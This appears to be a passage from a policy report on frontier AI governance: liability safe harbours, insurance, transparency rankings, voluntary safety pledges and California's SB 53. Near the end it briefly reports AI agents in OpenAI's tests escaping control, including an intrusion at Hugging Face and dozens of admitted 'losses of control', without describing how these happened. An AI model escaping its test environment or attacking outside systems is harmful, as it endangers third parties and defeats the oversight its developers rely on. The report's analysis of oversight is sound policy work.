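Critics also worry that developers will shape the standards that protect them. Weil compares private AI certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputation in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so the agencies had a reason to give high ratings. If AI developers can choose their certifier, they may pick the most lenient one.

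Supporters of a safe harbour have proposed ways to discourage lax certification. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. Hadfield similarly argues that a private regulator could lose its whole business if it failed to meet the government's goals.

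Weil replies that a government would use certifiers because it lacks expertise, but would need much of that expertise to police them. Hadfield answers that officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. This works fairly well for common harms that officials can count, such as car accidents, but badly for catastrophes, because several years without a biological attack would be little evidence of whether a certifier's tests were any good. A commission might also hesitate to use Ball's penalty if doing so would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day.

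Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the danger, so they would have a reason to inspect their clients properly. They could also reward openness by charging less to developers whose models were easy to evaluate, and no one would lose the right to sue.

But insurance depends on liability and information. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the law holds them liable. Insurers also know very little about AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they often cannot see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Weil also concedes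 that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer would go bankrupt before it paid for the losses.

### Company forecasts

The best evidence that a safe harbour can increase disclosure comes from the stock market. Companies that published sales or earnings forecasts risked shareholder lawsuits if the forecasts turned out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protected forecasts if, for example, the company attached meaningful warnings about what might make them wrong.

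Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical firms. After the Act, significantly more of the firms issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. An earlier version, described by Newswise, covered 547 firms and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Its conclusion contradicted the Securities and Exchange Commission's report that the Act had little effect on disclosure.

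Comparing the years before and after one law is not conclusive, especially for technology firms in the mid-1990s, when much else in the industry was changing. But other research also suggests that firms responded to the conditions of the shield. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) reports that firms with a higher risk of lawsuits published more warnings, updated them more and made them easier to read. When the risk of lawsuits later fell, firms did not remove the warnings.

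There is also some evidence on legal certainty. *Do the Merits Matter More* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found a link between a firm's accounts and the outcome of lawsuits against it after the Act, but not before, and concluded that the Act discouraged frivolous cases. The Act also made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring in other ways, so the protection for forecasts may explain little of this effect.

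Companies in this case, like frontier AI developers, feared that their own publications would help people sue them. But the Act protected what companies said, and publishing a sales forecast does not make a company more dangerous, so we cannot infer from the studies whether AI developers with a safe harbour would take less care. Investors can also check a sales forecast against actual sales within a year, whereas a developer's estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe may never be properly tested.

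### Doctors who follow guidelines

Medicine offers better evidence about care. Several proposals would protect doctors who follow recognised guidelines from malpractice claims. Kachalia and colleagues reviewed closed malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated how such a rule would have changed them (*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, 2014).

The safe harbour would hardly have helped the doctors. According to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, only 3 of 970 claims would have switched to the doctor's favour, while 14 would probably have gone against the doctor for ignoring a guideline. The possible benefit to patients was larger, because following the guidelines would have prevented injury in 41 cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* gives this as 63.1% of the claims in which doctors had strayed from the guidelines, which implies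 about 65 such claims.

These 41 patients would have benefited only if the rule had changed how their doctors behaved, and a review of old claims cannot show whether it would have. US states that tried similar rules saw little effect on claims or costs.

Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality*, used reforms such as caps on damages to estimate how much liability improves treatment, and found only a modest effect. Supporters of AI shields could reasonably cite this as evidence that weakening liability might not reduce care very much. But malpractice law mostly compares doctors with other doctors, so it gives them little reason to do better than normal practice. Unlike doctors, developers also rarely meet the people they might harm.

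The bigger difference is that medical guidelines can draw on clinical trials, whereas Hadfield describes current tests of AI models for dangerous behaviour as largely improvised and constantly changing. A guideline that would have prevented 41 injuries in Oregon is a much better basis for a safe harbour than a test that developers may abandon next year.

### Companies that report their own pollution

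The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report and fix their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied whether companies that reported themselves were really policing their operations. Regulators apparently thought so, because they moved inspections and other enforcement away from these companies. The paper also found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance.

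In the 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this at facilities that had mostly obeyed the law before, but no such effect at those with worse records.

Companies also seem to have reported mostly minor problems. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico of cases from 1994 to 1999, in which more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed were failures of reporting or record-keeping. An AI developer might similarly use a safe harbour to report a late document but not a model that had escaped its controls.

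Companies chose whether to take part, so some of those that improved might have done so anyway. This is a problem for a legislature deciding whether protection will cause improvement, though it matters little to a regulator deciding whom to inspect.

Of the four examples, this one most resembles a scheme for reporting AI incidents, because a company has to disclose a problem and then fix it. But pollution inspectors know what to measure and can visit a factory to check. The policy reduces government penalties but leaves injured neighbours free to sue. This example therefore supports smaller fines for AI developers that report their own violations of a law like SB 53, but gives little support to immunity from victims' claims.

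### Cybersecurity programmes

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the closest legal match. It gives a company that suffers a data breach an affirmative defence against claims of careless security if its written security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Connecticut passed a weaker version in 2021 that only rules out punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.

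Ohio's law doesn't require companies to publish anything, so it provides no evidence on whether a shield makes them more open. Its effect on security would also be hard to measure, because a fall in reported breaches could mean either better security or more secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most organisations used to keep incidents such as ransomware attacks quiet because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation.

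Cybersecurity also differs from frontier AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Its frameworks cover familiar controls, such as limiting access to sensitive files, and a typical data breach harms people much less than a pathogen made with an AI model's help would. An AI developer could follow every step of a general risk framework and still miss a dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for.

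### Conditions for a worthwhile shield

A legislature that can require a disclosure should usually do so, since compulsory disclosure obtains the information without weakening the developer's incentive to take care. A safe harbour makes more sense for information that a law cannot easily specify in advance, such as a near miss that a developer would otherwise have kept to itself.

If the only aim is candour, the law could copy the 1995 Act and protect the document instead of the conduct. For example, it could stop claimants from using a voluntarily published test as proof that the developer knew of a danger, but let them prove that knowledge with other evidence. This would still weaken deterrence if the other evidence was poor, so the developer should also have to fix what it reports, as polluters must.

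The shield should be no larger than necessary. In the worked example, the law halves damages for a developer that discloses and installs the filter, but any reduction that takes damages below $1.9 billion would make this better for the developer than silence. Victims could therefore keep almost 95% of their compensation. Real lawmakers will not know the exact figure, but they can start with smaller fines or a limit on punitive damages before they consider immunity.

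The required precautions need to reduce risk, and someone the developer did not choose should check them before and after release. The environmental evidence also suggests excluding developers with a poor record, or at least inspecting them more closely. Otherwise the safe harbour may protect companies that report small mistakes but don't change their practices.

Catastrophes need separate treatment because neither liability nor insurance can cover them fully. Ball suggests that a legislature could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, and offer only a presumption of reasonable care for larger ones. The Illinois bill did the reverse and offered immunity only for the largest disasters. Weil proposes making every frontier developer pay a share if any one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after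 a reactor accident. He would also allow punitive damages after a near miss, when the developer can still afford to pay them.

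## Have rankings and voluntary pledges changed what developers do?

Rankings and voluntary pledges have so far persuaded some developers to publish more, but there is much less evidence that they have made developers more careful. Both rely on reputation. A developer that scores badly or breaks a promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill. If developers fear these losses enough, lawmakers have less need to offer them legal protection in exchange for disclosure.

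### Three years of transparency scores

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Both changes are partly due to how the team ran the index.

In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index team searched for information that companies had already published. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to write reports, and 14 did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures the average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the rise since 2023.

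AI21 Labs's score rose from 25 points to 75 in about six months, and both scores were for the same model, Jurassic-2. The company had already trained the model in 2023, so the higher score came from telling the public more and can't reflect a change in training. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2 while taking part in the index. OpenAI was also scored on the same model, GPT-4, in both years, and gained one point.

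Some of the new information was substantial. The AI company Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Several companies earned points more easily, on the treatment of data workers, by clarifying that they did not use outside data workers.

In 2025 the index's team changed most of the indicators, scored a different set of companies and received half as many reports. The table shows the nine companies that have scores for both 2024 and 2025. Some of the 2024 scores are calculated from the score changes the team published.

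| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of these nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
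| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

The nine companies scored in both years fell by 6.1 points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. The other 11.1 points come from changes in which companies the team scored. The five developers scored only in 2024 averaged 62.6, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. In 2024 a developer could avoid a score by not writing a report, so the average covered only companies willing to take part. xAI was invited that year but did not take part. The team scored it anyway in 2025, and it got 14.

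Even the 6.1-point drop may overstate how much these nine companies cut back their disclosures. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Scores for the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points on average, but without IBM the average drop was 7.3 points. All of these comparisons also use two different lists of indicators, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

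Some companies, however, disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had used 6 × 10²³ computing operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its model. Wan and colleagues found that the company gave neither figure for its 2025 flagship and pointed instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier for GPT-4 but named no supplier for o3. It had also described how it detected and responded to misuse of GPT-4, including its use of automated detectors, human reviewers, warnings and bans. The o3 system card has much less information on this.

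Mistral's fall partly reflects a business decision to move from a 2024 flagship model that anyone could download to a closed one in 2025.

### Did the index cause any of this?

The best evidence that the index has an effect is the new information in the companies' reports. Companies wrote these reports because the index team asked them to, and would probably not have published most of that information at that time without the index. Wan and colleagues also say that companies developed internal processes for preparing the reports. These changes in what companies do are limited to how they handle disclosure.

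At the end of 2024, researchers could find nothing that IBM had published about how it protected its model weights. Its results in the 2025 index imply that it earned the point for describing its measures against theft. The index's team says that the index led some companies to make new disclosures on this subject. But IBM may have had the same protections all along, so the point does not show that its weights became harder to steal.

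It is harder to tell whether a bad score makes a company improve. If it did, companies scored in 2023 should have done better in 2024 than companies scored for the first time. They did, but by only one point on average. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could read the 2023 criteria and had the same chance to write reports, but it suggests that the request for a report mattered more than the embarrassment of an earlier score.

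Customers may also have influenced developers. Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers took part because their customers wanted to know more about their products. An index can make such requests easier by giving customers a list of questions, but developers are then responding partly to commercial pressure and not to the index alone.

The index's influence also seems to have weakened. The number of companies writing reports fell from 14 to 7 between 2024 and 2025, even though the team invited more companies. AI21 Labs, one of the companies that had responded most strongly in 2024, withheld some of the kinds of information about its next model that it had disclosed that year.

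Every major developer knows about the index and could have been influenced by it, so there is no obvious comparison group. This means we can't tell from the scores how much developers would have disclosed without the index. The average might have fallen further, since companies had growing commercial and legal reasons for secrecy.

The Future of Life Institute makes a stronger claim for its AI Safety Index. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies answered the latest one. Tegmark has an obvious interest in this being true, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed. xAI also answered the previous survey but not the latest one.

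The Foundation Model Transparency Index's papers do not document any developer testing a model more thoroughly, delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard because of its score. A developer could do any of these things privately, but one that did so to raise its score would have a good reason to mention it.

The index may have had more influence through legislators. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress. If so, some developers that ignored their scores may still disclose more because of the index.

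### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

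In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The method closely follows that of the transparency index, and two of the index's leaders, Bommasani and Klyman, helped write the study.

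The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%.

Companies did best where a promise suited their interests or required little from them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. The average score for watermarking and similar measures was 92.2%, but half of the companies got full credit because they made no models that generate sound or images.

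The companies did much worse on promises that cost more or exposed them to criticism. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

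A low score in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have met the other seven without publishing evidence of it. This matters most for security, where a company has good reason not to publish every detail.

A high score does not prove that the pledge changed anything. Most of these companies had commercial reasons to test their models, and some may have done so before they signed. Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with similar companies that had not signed, or with how the signatories behaved before the pledge. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child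 sexual exploitation from being detected.

The wording of the commitments made them hard to check. Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, without explaining what this involved. The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection met this standard. The study's two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of all scores, a lower rate than in the transparency index.

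The commitments also had a large loophole. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only those more powerful than the company's current best. A company that had not released such a model could reasonably say that the commitments did not yet apply to it. The researchers still scored each company's flagship model.

### The Seoul commitments

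The pledge companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites a civil society group's check of the original 16 signatories after the deadline. The group found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

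The pledge still seems to have had an effect, judging by when companies published their frameworks. In September 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul pledge can't explain those two. By March 2025, at least 11 companies had frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At least seven frameworks had therefore appeared in about six months.

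Hardly any more signatories published a framework in the rest of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, still had none late that year. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that one of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework, 17 months after the deadline.

Legal pressure may explain part of the rush. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice already called for developers to adopt a similar framework. But the EU's rules did not apply until August 2025, so companies preparing for them had no particular reason to publish by February. The Seoul pledge was probably more effective than the vaguer White House commitments because it had a deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for.

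Stelling and colleagues found that many of the frameworks' promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a document that did not change its testing or releases.

### Weakened promises to pause

The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds for severe risks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This part of the pledge deals most directly with conduct, and keeping it would require a developer to give up the most.

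In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning promises to pause on their own. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework, and promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the company's motive in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

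There is a serious argument for this condition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it may delay dangerous models by only a few weeks and leave less careful companies in the lead. The developer would also have less money and influence to improve safety, so a promise to pause even if others don't could make the world more dangerous.

But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. The condition removes that promise when it matters most, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, each could correctly point out that its competitors had not stopped, and all would carry on.

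The Seoul commitments did little to stop companies from weakening their promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, held in ETO's online archive of AI policy documents, allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore replace a strict promise with a weaker one and still follow that part of the pledge.

The change also barely affected Anthropic's overall score in the AI Safety Index. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the decision, but the company still came first both overall and for safety frameworks. A ranking puts little pressure on the leader if its competitors are weakening their promises at the same time.

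After Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026, outsiders could rely less on the company to stop if its safeguards were not good enough. This does not prove that the safeguards themselves got worse, because Anthropic could have kept the same tests and protections or improved them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they favour being able to slow down or halt work on frontier models, and the head of Google DeepMind has said that he would back a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

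### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman made it for OpenAI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could see unpublished tests and internal uses of a model, which no scorecard can cover. Their value would depend on what they could examine and whether they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

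On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reports that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

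The government's appointment of an official does not show that any company has changed what it does. Wang and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part. For the accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor, describe what it examined, and separate new measures from those the company already had.

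### Ratings that changed conduct elsewhere

The nearest example within AI comes from face recognition. An audit of systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii found that they were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those systems and also tested ones from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the first three companies had reduced their accuracy gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those the first audit had found.

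This is much stronger evidence than the transparency scores, because the researchers measured how the products behaved and had a comparison group. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. However, the sample is very small, and the companies may have differed in other ways. An accuracy gap is also easier to fix than most frontier risks, since a company can collect more varied photographs and run the test again. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a developer would stop a dangerous project.

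Ratings of companies' policies can have an influence too. Kogen studied the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat users' privacy and freedom of expression. She read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence, partly because campaigners could use its results. Interviews can show how a ranking enters a company's discussions, but they are weaker evidence of what the company would have done without it.

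The best-known study outside technology is Chatterji and Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). It examined several hundred firms and the environmental ratings that an independent agency produced for socially responsible investors. The agency had expanded its coverage, so many firms received their first rating without asking for it. The sample is therefore less likely to contain only firms that were already planning to improve.

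Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than firms with better ratings or none. They measured performance by toxic emissions, so the result reflects what firms did, not just what they published. The improvement came mainly from firms that could improve cheaply and firms in heavily regulated industries.

The transparency index shows a similar pattern at first sight. Of the six companies with scores in all three editions, Amazon and AI21 Labs scored lowest in 2023. By 2025, Amazon had gained 27 points and AI21 Labs 41. Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023, but Meta then lost 23 points and OpenAI 13. Anthropic and Google started in the middle and gained 10 points and 1 point respectively. Perhaps embarrassment led the low scorers to disclose more, while the high scorers felt less pressure to keep disclosing as much.

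But chance could produce much the same pattern. Companies with unusually low scores tend to rise and those with unusually high scores tend to fall, even if nobody reads the index. Chatterji and Toffel could partly address this problem by comparing rated firms with unrated ones, but the transparency index has no such comparison group. Even if embarrassment did cause the gains at Amazon and AI21 Labs, the index gives points for disclosure, whereas the polluters in the earlier study had to release fewer toxic chemicals to improve.

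## Do disclosure laws change what companies do?

A disclosure law might lead developers to publish new documents, write better ones, or build and test their models more carefully. Frontier AI laws have clearly produced new documents. It is hard to tell whether they have done anything more, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and developers report incidents to the state in confidence. Disclosure laws in other industries are much older, and economists have found that some reduced harm.

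### New documents

Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). xAI revised its safety framework the same month. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver published new versions of their main frameworks. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to its existing Preparedness Framework.

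All of these companies had a framework before SB 53, but the law seems to have encouraged some of them to write a second document for regulators. Anthropic, for example, now has both a compliance framework and its older Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a different policy.

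Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, notes that the changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website. Readers therefore can't check the changes Anthropic lists against the earlier versions.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, met more resistance. xAI challenged it in court, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government reported. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out a few weeks before AB 2013 took effect, so its low scores for disclosing data sources could serve as a baseline. If the next edition keeps the same indicators, it could show whether the law has raised those scores.

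### Are the frameworks getting better?

Zhu's study provides the most systematic evidence on how developers revise their frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the company would test, the threshold at which it would act, or how firmly it committed itself, such as by replacing "will" with "may". Zhu then checked whether the company had disclosed each material change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

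In eight of the 12 pairs, the company had published an account of the changes. These accounts failed to clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of the 252, the company mentioned the general subject without explaining what had changed or in which direction. It did not mention the other 118 at all. The accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

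SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks but not to list them, and there is no sign that this requirement has made revisions easier to follow. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% in later ones.

The table shows the six revisions in Zhu's study that came out after SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
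|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Google DeepMind | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Meta's revision is the most likely to be an improvement, since the company added 57 commitments and weakened only 11. But new commitments can be easy to meet, and Zhu did not score the quality of the frameworks.

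Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened, removed or moved them was slightly lower after SB 53 took effect, at 72% compared with 78% before. Without Anthropic, it fell from 76% to 60%. This is mildly encouraging, because the law could plausibly have made frameworks weaker by giving companies a reason to remove promises they could be fined for breaking. But the companies are not the same in both periods. OpenAI's only revision came before 2026, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Naver came after.

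The same problem affects the figures on how openly companies describe their changes. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts of revisions in both periods. The share of changes that Anthropic failed to identify rose from 56% in the earlier revision to 67% in the later one, while Google DeepMind's share fell from 75% to 48%.

xAI's revisions show how misleading it can be to look only at what companies publish as a deadline approaches. In December 2025 the company made nine material changes, of which five were additions and three strengthened a commitment. In June 2026 it weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. Zhu found no account from xAI of either revision. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the June changes were a "material modification", a term that SB 53 leaves undefined, the lack of a justification would appear to break the law. Zhu does not accuse xAI of this,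 and the company may have published a justification that the study missed.

The coding behind all these figures needs an independent check. Zhu designed the rules and settled the disputed cases, and only AI models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, repeated the coding. Anthropic's frameworks account for more of the changes than any other company's. The models' coding mostly matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had properly announced them.

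Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on 65 criteria shortly before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the 2026 versions on the same criteria would be a better test of quality, because it would show whether developers now promise more or have just written longer documents.

### Complaints and incident reports

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were unnecessary because the model could not work on its own for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

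The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty seems to have followed. The dispute led to an argument over what a document meant, but there is no sign that OpenAI added the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious test of California's law, SB 53. An official at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law requires a report on a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, KQED reports. OpenAI and outside investigators later published the details.

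The most informative disclosure about AI safety in 2026 therefore did not depend on SB 53's reporting rules, but it was incomplete. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that California says it has admitted, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Developers file their SB 53 reports through a confidential website run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office may redact the reports before sharing them with the governor and the legislature (CalMatters, 2025). Until the first yearly summary comes out in 2027, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports developers have filed, if any.

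### Enforcement so far

California has relied mainly on older laws to sue OpenAI over the attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support the case. But the state's central allegations are that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards, and California could have sued on those grounds before SB 53 existed.

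The lawsuit also shows how little officials can learn if a developer does not cooperate. The Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

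The European Commission sent information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. A request might lead to an order or a fine, but it does not show that a developer has broken the law or changed its behaviour. The Commission can at least follow changes in safety frameworks more easily than an outside researcher can. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must send its AI Office each new version within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why they changed it. Zhu points out that the office could use these files to count the changes each company fails to identify.

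A disclosure law can also inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. By this standard the law has had some success, though mostly by exposing its own gaps. In September 2026, after the attacks, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the range of incidents that developers must report (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, an expert panel issued recommendations, including a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). None of this had become law by early December.

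### Why comparing before and after isn't enough

OpenAI says it has responded to the Hugging Face attack by isolating its test environments more strictly, limiting their internet access and monitoring its agents more closely. If so, its conduct changed in SB 53's first year, but the attack is the obvious cause, and OpenAI might have made the same changes without any disclosure law.

The law's effects also have no clear start date. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), so companies had three months to prepare. Those that expected the law could have changed their practices earlier. The EU's duties had begun that August, and many developers had already promised at Seoul to publish frameworks. A researcher who compared 2025 with 2026 would measure the combined effect of these laws and promises,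 along with a year of rapid progress in AI.

Incident counts are especially hard to interpret. A developer that monitors its agents more closely will probably catch more of them misbehaving, so its reported incidents could rise as its safety improves. Reported incidents could also fall because the developer has stopped monitoring its agents.

To isolate a law's effect, researchers need to compare the companies it covers with similar companies it does not cover. Economists have made such comparisons in other industries, with mixed results.

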